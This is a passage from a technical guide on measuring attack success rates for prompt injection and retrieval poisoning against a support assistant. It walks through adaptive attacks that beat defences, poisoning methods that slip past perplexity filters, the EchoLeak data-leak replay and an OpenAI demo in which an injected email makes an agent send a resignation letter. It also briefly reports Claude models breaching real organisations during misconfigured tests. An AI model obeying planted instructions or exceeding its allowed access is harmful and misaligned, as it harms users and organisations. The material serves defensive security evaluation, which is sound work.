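The RAGuard study by Kumar and colleagues shows how much the choice of denominator affects the attack success rate (ASR). Its main text defines ASR as the share of queries for which a poisoned document outranks the correct one and misleads the model. According to a table caption, however, the researchers calculated ASR only over queries where a poisoned document was among the retrieved candidates, which left between 33 and 190 of the 1,000 queries.

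The table below shows the results for an ordinary embedding-based retriever with no defence. Multiplying each published rate by its denominator gives the number of successful attacks.

| Poisoned share of the corpus | Queries counted | Successful attacks | Published ASR | Share of all 1,000 queries |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 33 | 2 | 6.1% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 69 | 7 | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| 20% | 139 | 4 | 2.9% | 0.4% |
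| 30% | 190 | 10 | 5.3% | 1.0% |

As poisoning increased from 5% to 30%, the published ASR fell from 6.1% to 5.3%, but the number of misled queries rose from two to ten. The published rate is useful for studying what happens after retrieval, but a company that wants to know how many answers go wrong needs the last column.

Neither column is an end-to-end ASR, which would divide successes by the number of planted documents. At 10% poisoning, there were probably about 100 planted documents, so the end-to-end ASR would be around 7%. The same seven successes can give a rate of 10.1%, about 7% or 0.7%, depending on the denominator.

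Kumar and colleagues report that their filter reduced the ASR to zero at 10% poisoning, a drop from only seven successful attacks to none. They acknowledge that they tested few queries and say that zero is not a guarantee.

### Repeated attempts

A real attacker can try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

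$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

With *p* = 2% and *k* = 50, this is about 64%. A low success rate per attempt can therefore still be alarming if the attacker keeps trying.

Attempts against a retrieval index are seldom independent, because the search usually returns the same chunks when someone repeats a question. Suppose 10 of the company's 200 planted documents reach the model, and the model follows each of them 40% of the time. The end-to-end ASR is 2%. If a tester asks all 200 questions 50 times each, each of the 10 retrieved documents will almost certainly succeed at least once, but the other 190 never will. The share of probes that succeed at least once is therefore 5%, whereas applying the formula to the average ASR gives 1 − (1 − 0.02)^50, or about 64%. When the chance of success differs between probes, using the average overestimates this share, even if the repeats of each probe are independent.

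Repeating one prompt can succeed less often than the formula predicts, even when the model always receives the prompt. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) collected two replies to each test prompt from a small model. It projects that an attacker who sent the same prompt ten times would succeed at least once 93.6% of the time, after allowing for the similarity between replies to the same prompt. If the ten attempts were independent, each with about a 50% chance of success, at least one would almost always succeed.

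Chouldechova and colleagues show how much the spread of probabilities matters. They sent 100 harmful prompts to two Llama 2 models under 49 settings and collected 49 replies to each prompt under each setting. The success rate for a single reply stayed around 20%, except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how random the replies are). But the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 replies rose as the replies became more random. Many prompts became less likely to succeed on any one try, while others went from almost no chance to a small one, which is often enough to produce a success in 49 tries.

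They use this to criticise a comparison by Huang and colleagues, who reported an ASR of 89% for their own jailbreak and 31% for an older one. The new method got 392 replies to each prompt and counted a success if the most promising one was harmful. The older method got one reply per prompt. Even if each reply has only a 1% chance of being harmful, 392 independent tries have a 98% chance of producing at least one harmful reply, so the comparison did not show that the new method was better.

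In another experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues sent ordinary harmful prompts 50 times each at a very high temperature and got at least one success for 83% of them. The best jailbreak in an earlier study scored 88% on the same model, with a different judge. The appliance company should test at the temperature its assistant uses. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) takes this approach, collecting 100 answers to each of 50 requests at the software's default temperature.

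### When attackers revise their attempts

The formula can also give too low a rate, because attackers learn from their failures. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark of injections in web content, tested seven AI agents on 1,024 tasks. The attacker started each attack with the original injection and could then revise it, up to a total of 64 attempts. The table compares the results for four of the agents with what 64 independent attempts would give.

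| Model | First attempt | Expected from 64 independent attempts | Observed with revision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 73% | 30.66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 85% | 92.87% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 27% | 65.23% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 32% | 95.41% |

The formula overestimates the risk for Sonnet 5 and underestimates it for the others. The choice of rate also changes which model looks safer. Attacks on Sonnet 5 succeeded four times as often as attacks on GPT-5.5 on the first attempt, but less than half as often after revision. A company choosing a model from first-attempt rates could easily pick the one more vulnerable to revised attacks.

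The argument for repeated testing goes back at least to January 2025, when the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. Agent hijacking is indirect prompt injection against AI agents. According to Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations*, repeating the attacks raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, just two attempts would give a slightly higher rate, 82%. Some tasks were probably easy to attack and others very hard, so extra attempts changed few results.

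### Which rate to report

The main measure in *DUMA-Bench* (2026), a security benchmark for AI agents, is the per-attempt rate, which is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts. Other studies report the share of goals that an attacker achieves at least once. A third option is to count only the goals where every attempt succeeds.

The share of tasks an agent completes at least once can be much higher than the share it completes on every attempt. *Bank-World* (2026) tested agents on ordinary banking tasks, with no attacker, and gave each agent eight attempts at each of 25 tasks. In one setting, an agent running on Gemini completed 19 tasks (76%) at least once but none all eight times. A bank's customer needs the agent to work every time, but an attacker may need only one success.

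The per-attempt rate is the better headline figure for tracking an index over time because extra attempts do not raise it. An at-least-once rate better reflects the risk from a persistent attacker, but it means little without the number of attempts.

The number of attempts before the first success is also useful. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) describes a public contest in which teams tried to get injections past different defences. Teams that succeeded needed an average of 89 attempts against a text classifier and 506 against a language model that looked for attacks. The standard deviations were larger than the averages, at 426 and 948. A few persistent teams probably pulled the averages up, so a median would be more informative. The averages also leave out teams that never succeeded.

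An attacker who plants a document doesn't need to repeat the attack. If a false warranty claim is in the index and 50 customers ask about the warranty in their own words, each different wording is another chance for the search to return the claim and for the model to repeat it.

### Severity and real questions

The number of customers harmed depends on what they ask. The company can weight each probe by how common its question is:

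$$\text{ASR}_w = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, y_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 if probe *i* succeeds and 0 if it fails, and $w_i$ is its weight. Suppose 100 of the 200 probes are about warranties and 20 of those succeed. The other 100 are about deliveries, and 4 succeed. The unweighted ASR is 12%. If 10% of customers' questions on these subjects are about warranties, the weighted ASR is 5.6%.

If warranty questions then rise to 30% after the Christmas sales, the weighted rate becomes 8.8%, even though every probe's result is the same. The increase matters because more customers are now at risk, but it doesn't mean the index has become easier to attack. To measure whether it has, the company needs to keep the weights fixed or use the unweighted rate.

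Real questions also make the probes more relevant. The questions built into *raginject* are often off-topic for a company's own documents, so users can supply their own. However, traffic is a poor guide to what attackers want. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest drawing goals from real interactions, which makes sense for jailbreaks because the attacker types the prompt. In corpus poisoning, the customer asking the question is usually the victim, and the attacker may prefer a rare question with a valuable answer, such as where to send a large refund.

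Some successes are also much worse than others. *BrowseSafe++* separates attacks that only change an agent's answer from those that change something in the application the agent is using. With revision, attacks on the answer succeeded 40.57% of the time against Sonnet 5 and 97.00% against Kimi K2. The more serious attacks, on the application, succeeded 7.90% of the time against Sonnet 5 and 91.41% against Kimi K2. One combined rate would hide how much the two models differ on the serious attacks.

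The company could instead give each attack a severity weight, for example by counting one leaked address as 20 wrong delivery dates. But the 20 is a matter of opinion, and a large fall in wrong delivery dates could hide a new leak. Separate rates for each kind of attack are easier to interpret. They still don't show which kind the assistant resists best, because the probes for one kind may be harder. Chouldechova and colleagues liken comparing such rates to giving a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate-level test in another.

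### A specification for the support assistant

The company could define its metric as follows and keep the definition with every result.

| Item | Definition |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To estimate how often a planted ticket or supplier page has its intended effect when a customer asks the question it targets |
| Attacker | An outsider who can write tickets or edit a supplier page, and who knows the subject of the question but not its exact wording |
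| Probes | 80 false facts, 80 hidden instructions with canaries and 40 blocked answers, each with one planted document and one question taken from real customer traffic |
| Success | The assistant states the false fact as true, follows the hidden instruction, or fails to answer a question that it can answer without the planted document |
| Control | Ask each question on the same day without the planted document. Exclude a probe if the intended effect appears anyway, if the assistant cannot answer a blocked-answer question, or if the false fact has become true. State how many probes this removes |
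| System | The current index at full size, with the chunking, search, reranker, instructions, model and temperature that customers get. Plant one document at a time |
| Attempts | Five replies to each question, with no changes to the document between them. Report attacks that testers revise separately, with the number of attempts |
| Main rate | End-to-end ASR per attempt: successful replies divided by all replies for valid probes. Count a document that ingestion rejects or the search misses as five failures |
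| Other figures | Number of documents left after each stage, influence rate, share of probes with at least one success in five, and a separate ASR for each of the three aims |
| Weighting | None in the main rate. Report a second rate weighted by customers' questions in a fixed month |
| Serious cases | Describe individually every success that reveals private data or triggers an action, however low the rate |
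| Changes | If the attacker, the success rules or the mix of probes changes, run the old and new versions together once and start a new series |

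## Assembling the attacks: fixed probes, variants, replays and new attacks

The appliance company's specification defines a successful attack but leaves open which 200 attacks to use. Repeating the same 200 every quarter makes the results comparable but never tests the assistant against techniques invented after launch. If the company writes 200 new attacks every quarter instead, it can't tell whether a change in the rate comes from the assistant or from the attacks. It therefore needs several pools of attacks with different purposes.

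The company keeps the fixed probes unchanged so that runs on different dates are comparable. Variants are altered versions of known attacks, such as the same false warranty claim in German. They show whether the assistant resists a technique or only one wording of it. Replays are rebuilt from attacks seen in an incident, a bug report or a publication, and they show whether an attack that worked elsewhere also works here. People or software can also devise new attacks against the current system, which gives some idea of what a determined attacker could do today.

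Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, suggest a similar mixture for testing AI agents on security tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities. They would keep some tasks fixed so that results can be compared over time, and draw others from recent disclosures. They compare a good security benchmark to a consumer price index, whose basket of goods changes as people buy different things. This is an argument, not an experimental result, but the same reasoning applies to a retrieval index.

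### Choosing variants

Variants are most informative when each one changes a single feature of the original. If the original is a ticket that claims a ten-year warranty, the company can reword the claim, translate it, put it in a table, move it from the start of the ticket to the end, or attribute it to the manufacturer. If only the version attributed to the manufacturer succeeds, the engineers know that the model gives too much weight to claimed authority. They could not learn this from a single variant that made all five changes.

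Some of these changes affect the search as well as the model. A claim at the end of a long ticket may end up in a different chunk, and a German claim may score lower against an English question. The company should therefore record how far each variant got, as it does for other probes.

A large number of attacks doesn't guarantee variety. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) classifies prompt injection benchmarks by the user's task, the attacker's instruction and the route the injection takes. LLMail-Inject has 208,095 unique attacks, but all target an email assistant. Another benchmark, StepJack, splits each attack across several pieces of content that work only when the agent processes them together. The appliance company plants one document at a time, so its test would miss such an attack. To include one, it would have to plant all the pieces together, count them as one probe and leave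 the result out of the main rate.

Language models can write variants quickly, but Abdelnabi and colleagues warn of circularity when one AI system generates tests for another with the same biases, and they recommend using a variety of models. Otherwise, the tests may cover only a narrow range of weaknesses. The appliance company could also ask its support staff to write some of the tickets, since they know how real customers complain.

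### Turning an incident into a replay

The company could adapt EchoLeak, the email that made Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data through the web address of an image, by using a long support ticket instead. It could build the replay as follows:

1. Reproduce the attack on an isolated copy of the system, preferably a version known to be vulnerable. Otherwise, a failure could mean that the assistant is safe or that the testers rebuilt the attack badly.
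2. Remove anything harmful. Here, the testers would replace the attacker's server with an address the company controls and the customer data with invented records.
3. Substitute a canary for the harmful result. The ticket now asks for a meaningless code word in the image address, and the probe succeeds if the code word appears there.
4. Record where the attack came from, when it happened, when it became public, which system it worked against and what the testers changed.
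5. Check for duplicates by comparing how the attacks work as well as their wording.
6. Generate variants, changing one feature at a time.
7. Hold some of the results back from the people who build the defences.

The canary's length can change how difficult the attack is. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, tested whether planted text could make Google's Gemini models send private data to an attacker. With every attack method they tried, password reset tokens, which averaged 65 characters, were harder to steal than passport or social security numbers of ten characters or fewer. They think the length was probably the reason. If the original incident involved a long secret, a short code word could make the replay too easy, so the canary should be about as long as the secret it replaces.

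Checking for duplicates matters because many attackers copy the same templates. Twenty incident reports could easily describe the same attack, and a company that made a replay from each would count that attack 20 times.

It's better to hold back whole families of attacks than individual variants. If engineers train a filter on nine rewordings of a ticket and test it on the tenth, they learn only whether it recognises that ticket. Google trained Gemini 2.5 on attacks that misused an email tool but held back attacks on a calendar tool. Shi and colleagues then attacked the model with TAP, software that repeatedly rewrites an injection and keeps the most promising versions. On email, TAP's success rate fell from 99.8% against Gemini 2.0 to 53.6% against Gemini 2.5, but on the calendar it fell only from 100% to 94.6%. With another automated method, the rate fell by about 38% on both tools, so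 how well the training carried over depended on the attack.

### Programmes at Google and OpenAI

*Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes a programme that includes several of these steps. Google collects new attacks from its human testers, its automated red team, public reports, and outside researchers whom it rewards for reporting vulnerabilities. Staff reproduce each attack, check for duplicates, classify it by technique and impact, and assign it to someone. A system called Simula then generates synthetic variants. Google trains its defences on some of these and keeps others for validation.

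Google measures a defence by simulating attacks on applications such as Gmail and Docs with the defence switched on and then off. The appliance company could test its spam filter or reranker the same way. This can show how much one defence contributes, whereas comparing results from two dates can show only that the attack success rate has changed.

Gavish's page is a useful description of the process, but it doesn't show how well the process works. Its only figure is a 75% boost to synthetic data generation, and he doesn't explain whether this refers to speed or volume. He also claims that Gemini has become much better at ignoring injected instructions and that attacks succeed less often, but he doesn't publish success rates, validation results or the number of attacks in the catalogue.

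OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) focuses on finding new attacks. Atlas is a web browser with an AI agent that can click and type for the user. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error that strengthens successful behaviour, to train a language model to attack this agent. The attacking model can send a draft injection to a simulator, which returns a full record of how the agent would reason and act. The model then revises the draft and tries again, often several times.

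In OpenAI's demonstration, the attacking model plants an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asks for an out-of-office reply, the agent finds the email and sends the chief executive a resignation letter instead. OpenAI says the attacking model also found strategies that had not appeared in its human testing or in outside reports. OpenAI used the findings to train a new version of the agent, which it released to all Atlas users. OpenAI can also feed techniques observed in real attacks into the same process, much as a company would with replays.

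OpenAI doesn't report the success rate before or after the update, or the number of new strategies. A reader can't tell whether the new agent resists 20% or 90% of the attacks that prompted the update.

OpenAI's attacking model has an advantage over outsiders because it has access to the agent's private reasoning. The appliance company may not have that access if it rents its language model, but it can see which chunks the search returned and how they scored. With these results, its testers can revise a planted ticket much faster than a customer who sees only the replies.

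### Attacks that respond to the defence

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using attacks adapted to each defence. The defences add instructions to the prompt, train the model on known attacks, use a separate detector, or rely on a check meant to be hidden from the attacker. Most of the original studies had reported attack success rates close to zero.

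Nasr and colleagues chose attack methods to suit each defence. One method uses the model's internal calculations to select words, another uses reinforcement learning, and a third has a language model repeatedly rewrite the most promising attempts. They also held a contest for more than 500 people, with $20,000 in prizes. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. For example, the developers of MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, had reported an attack success rate of 2%, but the rewriting method reached 96%.

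The table compares this rewriting method with a single fixed injection template when the agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Model Armor and PIGuard are detectors. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request and checks whether it takes the same actions.

| Defence | Fixed template | Automated rewriting |
|---|---:|---:|
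| None | 30% | 100% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% |

MELON and PIGuard appear to block every attack when tested with the fixed template. Relying on a fixed set is even more misleading for GPT-5 Mini, where the template never worked, even with no defence, but automated rewriting succeeded 75% of the time. A company that tested that model with only the template would have measured a 0% attack success rate before and after every change to its defences.

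The two columns aren't directly comparable, because the rewriting method could make up to 800 attempts at each task and needed only one success. Some of the gap therefore comes from extra attempts rather than adaptation. But most attacks needed far fewer than 800. For the five rows in the table, the median number of attempts before the first success was between 13 and 46.

Human contestants found attacks that automated rewriting missed. In the 29 scenarios that both attempted, at least one contestant succeeded in every scenario, while automated rewriting succeeded in 69%. But this compares hundreds of people with one program, and the best contestant who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%.

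*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) later found a smaller gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. With a small model, the strongest fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the strongest adaptive attack 41.8%. With a second model, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. Adaptive attacks succeeded at most 50% of the time against the strongest defences on the fixed benchmark, which included MELON, PIGuard and MetaSecAlign. Nasr and colleagues had much more success against these three. The two studies used different models and attack methods, so an adaptive success rate depends on the attacker as well as the defence. The company shouldn't treat it as an upper limit.

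Shi and colleagues show how an old test set can mislead. Their 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time on that model but only 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. They say they would have overestimated the new model's resistance if they had stopped there. When they used TAP to develop attacks against Gemini 2.5 itself, its best attack succeeded 94.6% of the time on the calendar tool. That figure comes from one scenario, while the 18% covers five other tools, so the true gap may be smaller. Even so, TAP's results showed hardly any improvement over Gemini 2.0 in that scenario.

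Old attacks are still worth keeping, because a company that tests only with adaptive attacks could miss a weakness that an older attack would reveal. Shi and colleagues also compared adaptive and non-adaptive attacks on Gemini 2.0 in 24 combinations of defence and attack method. The adaptive attack did at least as well in 16, but in the other eight, the non-adaptive attacks, which were developed against the undefended model, worked better. The researchers suspect that some defences interfere with the software that searches for attacks without stopping the attacks themselves.

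None of these experiments included a search, so the end-to-end rate for new attacks on the index will probably be lower than they suggest. Someone attacking the support assistant also has to wait for the software to ingest each revision.

### A set frozen in January

If the company chose its fixed set in January 2026 and used PoisonedRAG and Joint-GCG for the false facts, the set would lack two methods published later that year.

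The attack in *SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) starts with a genuine passage that already ranks first for the target question. It changes some of the words while keeping the text fluent and the ranking high, then uses a language model to add a sentence with the false claim in the same style. Without a filter, this attack succeeded 57.5% of the time on Natural Questions, compared with 62.8% for Joint-GCG.

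The order changes if the company rejects text with high perplexity, a measure of how improbable the wording is under a language model. Qian's filter caught 94.2% of the Joint-GCG documents but only 8.7% of Qian's new documents. If the filter caught effective and ineffective documents equally often, about 4% of the Joint-GCG attacks would still succeed, compared with about 52% of Qian's. Human readers flagged 14.7% of Qian's documents as suspicious, compared with 56.7% of PoisonedRAG's and 7.3% of genuine ones.

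Qian's method requires access to the embedding model to choose the word changes. In Qian's tests on systems with other embedding models, the same documents reached the top ten results 64.7% of the time on average, down from 84.6%.

In *Divide and Doubt*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) plant five passages for each question. Four support the false answer in different styles and with different arguments, and the fifth casts doubt on the evidence for the correct answer. This variety helps the passages get past defences that look for groups of similar passages. Against one such defence, TrustRAG, the PoisonedRAG attack succeeded 2.33% of the time on HotpotQA and the new attack 29%. With no defence, both succeeded about 90% of the time. The tests used only 100 questions from each dataset and three open-weight models, but the new attack did better than PoisonedRAG against TrustRAG with every model.

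If the company installed either kind of filter in February, its results on the frozen set could therefore improve sharply without any improvement against the newer attacks. Adding the new methods would change the result much less if it had no filter, so the company should choose which new attacks to add partly based on its own defences. *Divide and Doubt* would also need a separate series, because it plants five passages at once.

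### Why a fixed set gets easier

A fixed set can become too easy even if nobody invents a new attack. Suppose 12 of 100 fixed probes succeed, and the engineers write 12 filter rules, one for the wording of each successful document. None of the 100 succeed in the next test, but about 12 of another 100 attacks of the same kind might still work. The 0% is accurate for the old documents but no longer a good estimate of how easily an outsider could attack the index.

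An assistant can become tuned to the fixed probes without anyone intending it. This happens when engineers try five versions of the standing instructions and keep the one with the lowest ASR on the fixed set, or when a supplier trains its language model on published attacks. Abdelnabi and colleagues note that researchers kept using old intrusion detection datasets for more than a decade, even though these had become obsolete within two years.

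The appliance company can check for this by sealing half of its fixed set. Engineers see every document and reply in the open half, but only the total for the sealed half. If the attack success rate falls from 12% to 0% in the open half but only to 10% in the sealed half, the engineers have probably made fixes for particular documents without fixing the underlying weakness. With 50 probes in each half, a small gap could easily be due to chance.

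A probe should leave the fixed set when it no longer represents an attack, for example because the kettle now has a ten-year warranty or the company has stopped selling it. If someone publishes a sealed probe, the company should move it to the open half or replace it.

Repeated failure isn't a good reason to retire a probe, because a later change to the software may let the attack work again. Dropping failed probes also raises the ASR. If the company removes 40 probes that have never succeeded, the ASR rises from 12% (12 of 100) to 20% (12 of 60), even though the assistant hasn't changed.

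The company should add probes on planned dates, perhaps once a year, so that nobody is tempted to change the set after a bad result. It should renew the set sooner if the fixed probes almost never succeed while new attacks often do. The past year's replays and new attacks are good candidates, but the company should draw from the failures as well as the successes, or the new set will start with an artificially high attack success rate. The company can then link the two series statistically by running the old and new sets on the same day.

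### Keeping the results separate

Adding new attacks makes the results impossible to compare if the company combines everything into one rate. The table shows two hypothetical tests, six months apart.

| Pool | First test | Second test |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fixed set | 12 of 100 (12%) | 6 of 100 (6%) |
| Variants | 6 of 40 (15%) | 8 of 40 (20%) |
| Replays | 3 of 30 (10%) | 3 of 30 (10%) |
| New attacks | 9 of 30 (30%) | 13 of 30 (43%) |
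| Combined | 30 of 200 (15%) | 30 of 200 (15%) |

The combined rate is 15% both times, but the separate rates suggest that the assistant has become better at resisting the fixed probes and no better at resisting other attacks. Some of these differences could be due to chance. The company should report the four series separately and never publish the combined figure.

Only the fixed set supports a simple comparison between dates, because the rate for new attacks also depends on who is attacking and how hard they try. In one task of the contest that Nasr and colleagues held, 9.3% of submissions succeeded against an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 23.8% succeeded when a detector called PromptGuard protected the same agent. The people who attacked the protected version were probably more skilled or had learned from earlier attempts, since the detector is unlikely to have made the agent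 easier to attack.

To separate the attackers' progress from changes in the assistant, the company can keep a copy of the system from the first test and run the second test's new attacks on it. If about 13 of the 30 succeed there too, the attackers have probably improved. If only five succeed, the assistant may have become weaker, but attacks developed against the current version are also less likely to work on the old one. Google runs its automated attacks against past and current versions of Gemini. The appliance company can test its old version only while its supplier still offers the old language model.

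### Dividing the 200 probes

A reasonable division for the support assistant would be:

| Pool | Number of probes | When to change them |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set | 100: 40 false facts, 40 hidden instructions and 20 blocked answers | Once a year |
| Variants | 40: eight fixed probes, each with five separate changes | New text for every test, with the same kinds of change |
| Replays | 30 | Add attacks as they appear and remove the oldest |
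| New attacks | 30 goals, with up to 50 attempts at each | Every test |

The fixed set is the largest because the company's main rate now comes only from it. The company should choose these 100 probes at random from the 200 in its launch test, keeping the same proportions of the three aims, and recalculate the launch rate for those 100. If it picked mostly probes that had succeeded, the rate would probably fall at the next test even if the defenses hadn't improved, because some of those successes were luck. The main drawback of this division is that cutting the set from 200 to 100 makes the margin of error about 40% wider.

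The 40 variants cover the five features, with eight each for wording, language, format, position and claimed authority. Because each variant comes from a probe in the fixed set, the company can compare it with the original on the same day. Eight variants are too few for a precise success rate, but if six of the eight German versions succeed and only one of their eight originals does, the engineers have found a problem with German.

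Thirty replays are probably enough for a company that removes duplicates. The engineers can use 15 of them to improve the defences while the testers hold back the other 15, with all attacks from the same family kept in the same group.

There are only 30 new attacks because each one takes so much work. They could need 1,500 replies at 50 attempts per goal, compared with 850 for the other 170 probes at five replies each. Ideally, people would write attacks for half the goals and software for the other half. Automated attacks need not be expensive, as Shi and colleagues spent less than $10 to develop a highly successful one against an undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash. *PIArena* (2026) offers a toolkit with ready-made attacks, including one that adapts to the defence. A small company could use these instead of building its own, but would still have to adapt them so that its own search retrieves them.

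Other systems may need a different division. For the repair technicians' assistant, with its closed index, the company could reasonably use 150 fixed probes to detect smaller changes after a software update, and use the remaining 50 mostly for replays of attacks by insiders or through suppliers' documents.

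## Running probes against a production index safely

If the appliance company plants its 200 attacks in the index that customers use, the assistant could promise a real customer a ten-year warranty that doesn't exist. Testing on a separate, smaller or simpler index avoids that risk, but the attack success rate may not apply to the real index.

### Four places to test

| Place | What it measures | What it misses | Whom it could harm |
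|---|---|---|---|
| Text handed straight to the model | Influence rate | Ingestion, search and reranker | Almost nobody, if the assistant's tools are fakes |
| Small staging index | Whether each stage works | Competition from the other documents | Customers whose tickets the company copied into it |
| Shadow index | All stages, at full size | Anything the company forgot to copy from production | Customers, if the copy leaks or a test document crosses into production |
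| Live index, test accounts only | The system customers use | Little, apart from any side effects of the access filter | Customers, if the filter or the clean-up fails |

Giving documents directly to the model, without running a search, is a quick way to test whether a change to the system prompt helps. In its developers' tests, *raginject* ran its 52 built-in attacks this way on five models. A defensive system prompt cut the attack success rate from 69% to 15% with GPT-4o mini and from 19% to 0% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, this kind of test includes documents that a real search would never return.

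A staging index can reveal faults in the test itself, such as a broken deletion step, but it gives a poor estimate of the retrieval rate. Suppose a planted ticket would rank fortieth among the company's 50,000 documents, and the staging index holds a random 500 of them. Each of the 39 higher-ranked documents has a 1% chance of being in the sample, so about two times in three the sample contains none of them and the ticket ranks first.

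A shadow index is a copy of the production index that is kept up to date and used for tests, so the tests cannot reach users. The company's software would send each new customer ticket to both indexes but send test tickets only to the shadow. The two can still return different results, because large indexes usually rely on approximate search, which skips most of the vectors to save time and sometimes misses a close match. The company can check for differences by sending 200 ordinary questions to both indexes and comparing the chunks returned. A full copy also creates a second place from which customers' private tickets could leak.

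On the live index, the company can label each planted chunk so that only test accounts can retrieve it. For all other accounts, the software has to filter out the planted chunks before it picks the top five. Otherwise, a planted ticket ranked third takes one of the five places, and an ordinary customer's answer is based on only four chunks.

### The procedure

The same steps apply to a staging, shadow or live index.

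1. Get written permission from the owner of every system the test will touch, and agree on who can stop it. The developers of *raginject* allow its use only on systems that the tester owns or has explicit permission to test. The appliance company can't edit its supplier's website, so it would put an altered copy of the supplier's page on a site of its own and point the shadow index's crawler there.
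2. Use harmless canaries for hidden instructions. A false fact about a real product has no harmless substitute, because the wrong answer is itself the damage. Those probes, and the ones that block answers, should stay out of any index that customers can search.
3. Tag every planted document with a unique reference and list it in a register outside the index. The word "test" shouldn't appear in the text, because the model might react to it and it would slightly change the chunk's vector. An ordinary ticket number works well.
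4. Insert the document the way an attacker would, here by submitting a ticket through the customer form. A tool that writes straight to the index skips the spam filter. Other pipelines have stricter checks. Vectara, for example, sells one in which an AI agent can inspect each record before the index accepts it.
5. Wait until the index holds the document, because a question that comes too early looks like a failed attack. It's safer to look the document up by its tag every minute than to wait for a fixed time. Some software needs a restart as well. In LlamaIndex, a toolkit for building RAG systems, a query engine that the tester created before the insertion will never find the new document.
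6. Ask the probe's question from a test account, in the words of an ordinary customer.
7. Check the search log to see whether the planted chunk reached the model's context. The tag should belong to this probe. Otherwise, a ticket left over from an earlier test could cause the false answer, and the new probe would get the credit.
8. Judge the reply, and save it with the retrieved chunks before deleting anything.
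9. Delete the ticket from the ticketing system as well as from the index. If the original stays, the next import will put it back.
10. Confirm the deletion by searching for the tag and asking the question again. Mukkuzhi, Uwayisenga and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost Echoes*, first made sure that a record ranked first for a query, then deleted it and looked for it in the top 40 results. They read the content that came back instead of trusting the database's status code.

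This is slow for attacks that testers revise. With up to 50 attempts at each of 30 new goals, plus the other 170 probes, a full test could plant 1,670 documents. Testing them one at a time, at 15 minutes each, would take more than 17 days. The company could give each of 20 test accounts its own label, so that the shadow index holds 20 planted tickets at once but each account can retrieve only one. The test would then take less than a day. Testers could also try early drafts directly on the model and plant only the promising ones.

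### Tools that send, pay or delete

Suppose the support assistant can issue refunds and send emails. If a planted ticket causes it to refund an order, the company loses the money even though the ticket was only a test. An email to a real customer is even harder to undo. Before testing, the engineers should replace each such tool with a stub, a fake version that accepts the same request and records it without carrying it out. The stub should return a realistic confirmation, because an error message might make the model stop or try something different.

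Stubs also make the results more reliable. Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (May 2026) announced RAMPART, an open-source framework for testing AI agents. According to Microsoft's *XPIA*, RAMPART changes a "safe" verdict to "undetermined" if it can read only the agent's text and has seen no tool calls. The agent may have sent the email without mentioning it. A stub that records every request shows whether the agent tried to send it.

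An attack can do harm without using a tool, as EchoLeak did by sending data out through an image URL. The test environment should therefore also block outgoing connections except to the services it needs. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*.

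Commercial test services may not provide full isolation. Microsoft's *AI Red Teaming Agent* describes a service that uses mock tools, which can only supply invented data and can't imitate how a real tool behaves. Microsoft also says its sandbox isn't completely locked down, so it restrains the attacks. A company that uses such a service still has to check what its own assistant can reach.

### Where planted documents linger

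A delete command often hides a record from search first and erases it later. A busy system may run several replicas, copies of the index that share the load, and these don't always update together. A tester who queries once may reach a replica that no longer returns the record while customers still reach one that does. The tester should therefore query each replica, or repeat the query until it has probably reached them all.

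Deleted records can disappear from search results within seconds. Mukkuzhi and colleagues ran 270 deletion checks across five vector databases and found no deleted record in the top 40 results. They waited two seconds after a deletion in Weaviate and Milvus and five in Pinecone before checking. They used small collections of invented records, so an index with a large backlog could take longer.

They also claim that a deleted record leaves a lasting trace in the index. In 53 of 54 comparisons, deleting the top result for a query changed the top five more than deleting a similar record did. But the similar record was already outside the top five. Deleting the top result always brings a new record into the top five, so this difference would appear even if no trace remained. This would also explain why the effect persisted after they rebuilt the whole index. The experiment gives the company little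 reason to worry about traces of this kind.

Caching is a better-documented problem. In *ConfusedPilot* (2024), researchers deleted a false sales report, but Microsoft's Copilot still answered from a cached copy and cited a dead link. A tester who only checked that the file was gone would have missed this.

Some systems keep old text in storage by design. *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (2026) describes a support assistant that searches only the latest snapshot of its content. Each refresh creates a new snapshot and keeps the previous one. In a system like this, a planted document in an old snapshot does no harm until an engineer restores that snapshot after a fault. Vectara's pipeline moves records that fail a check to a separate queue, and a probe there could enter the index weeks later if someone resubmits the whole queue.

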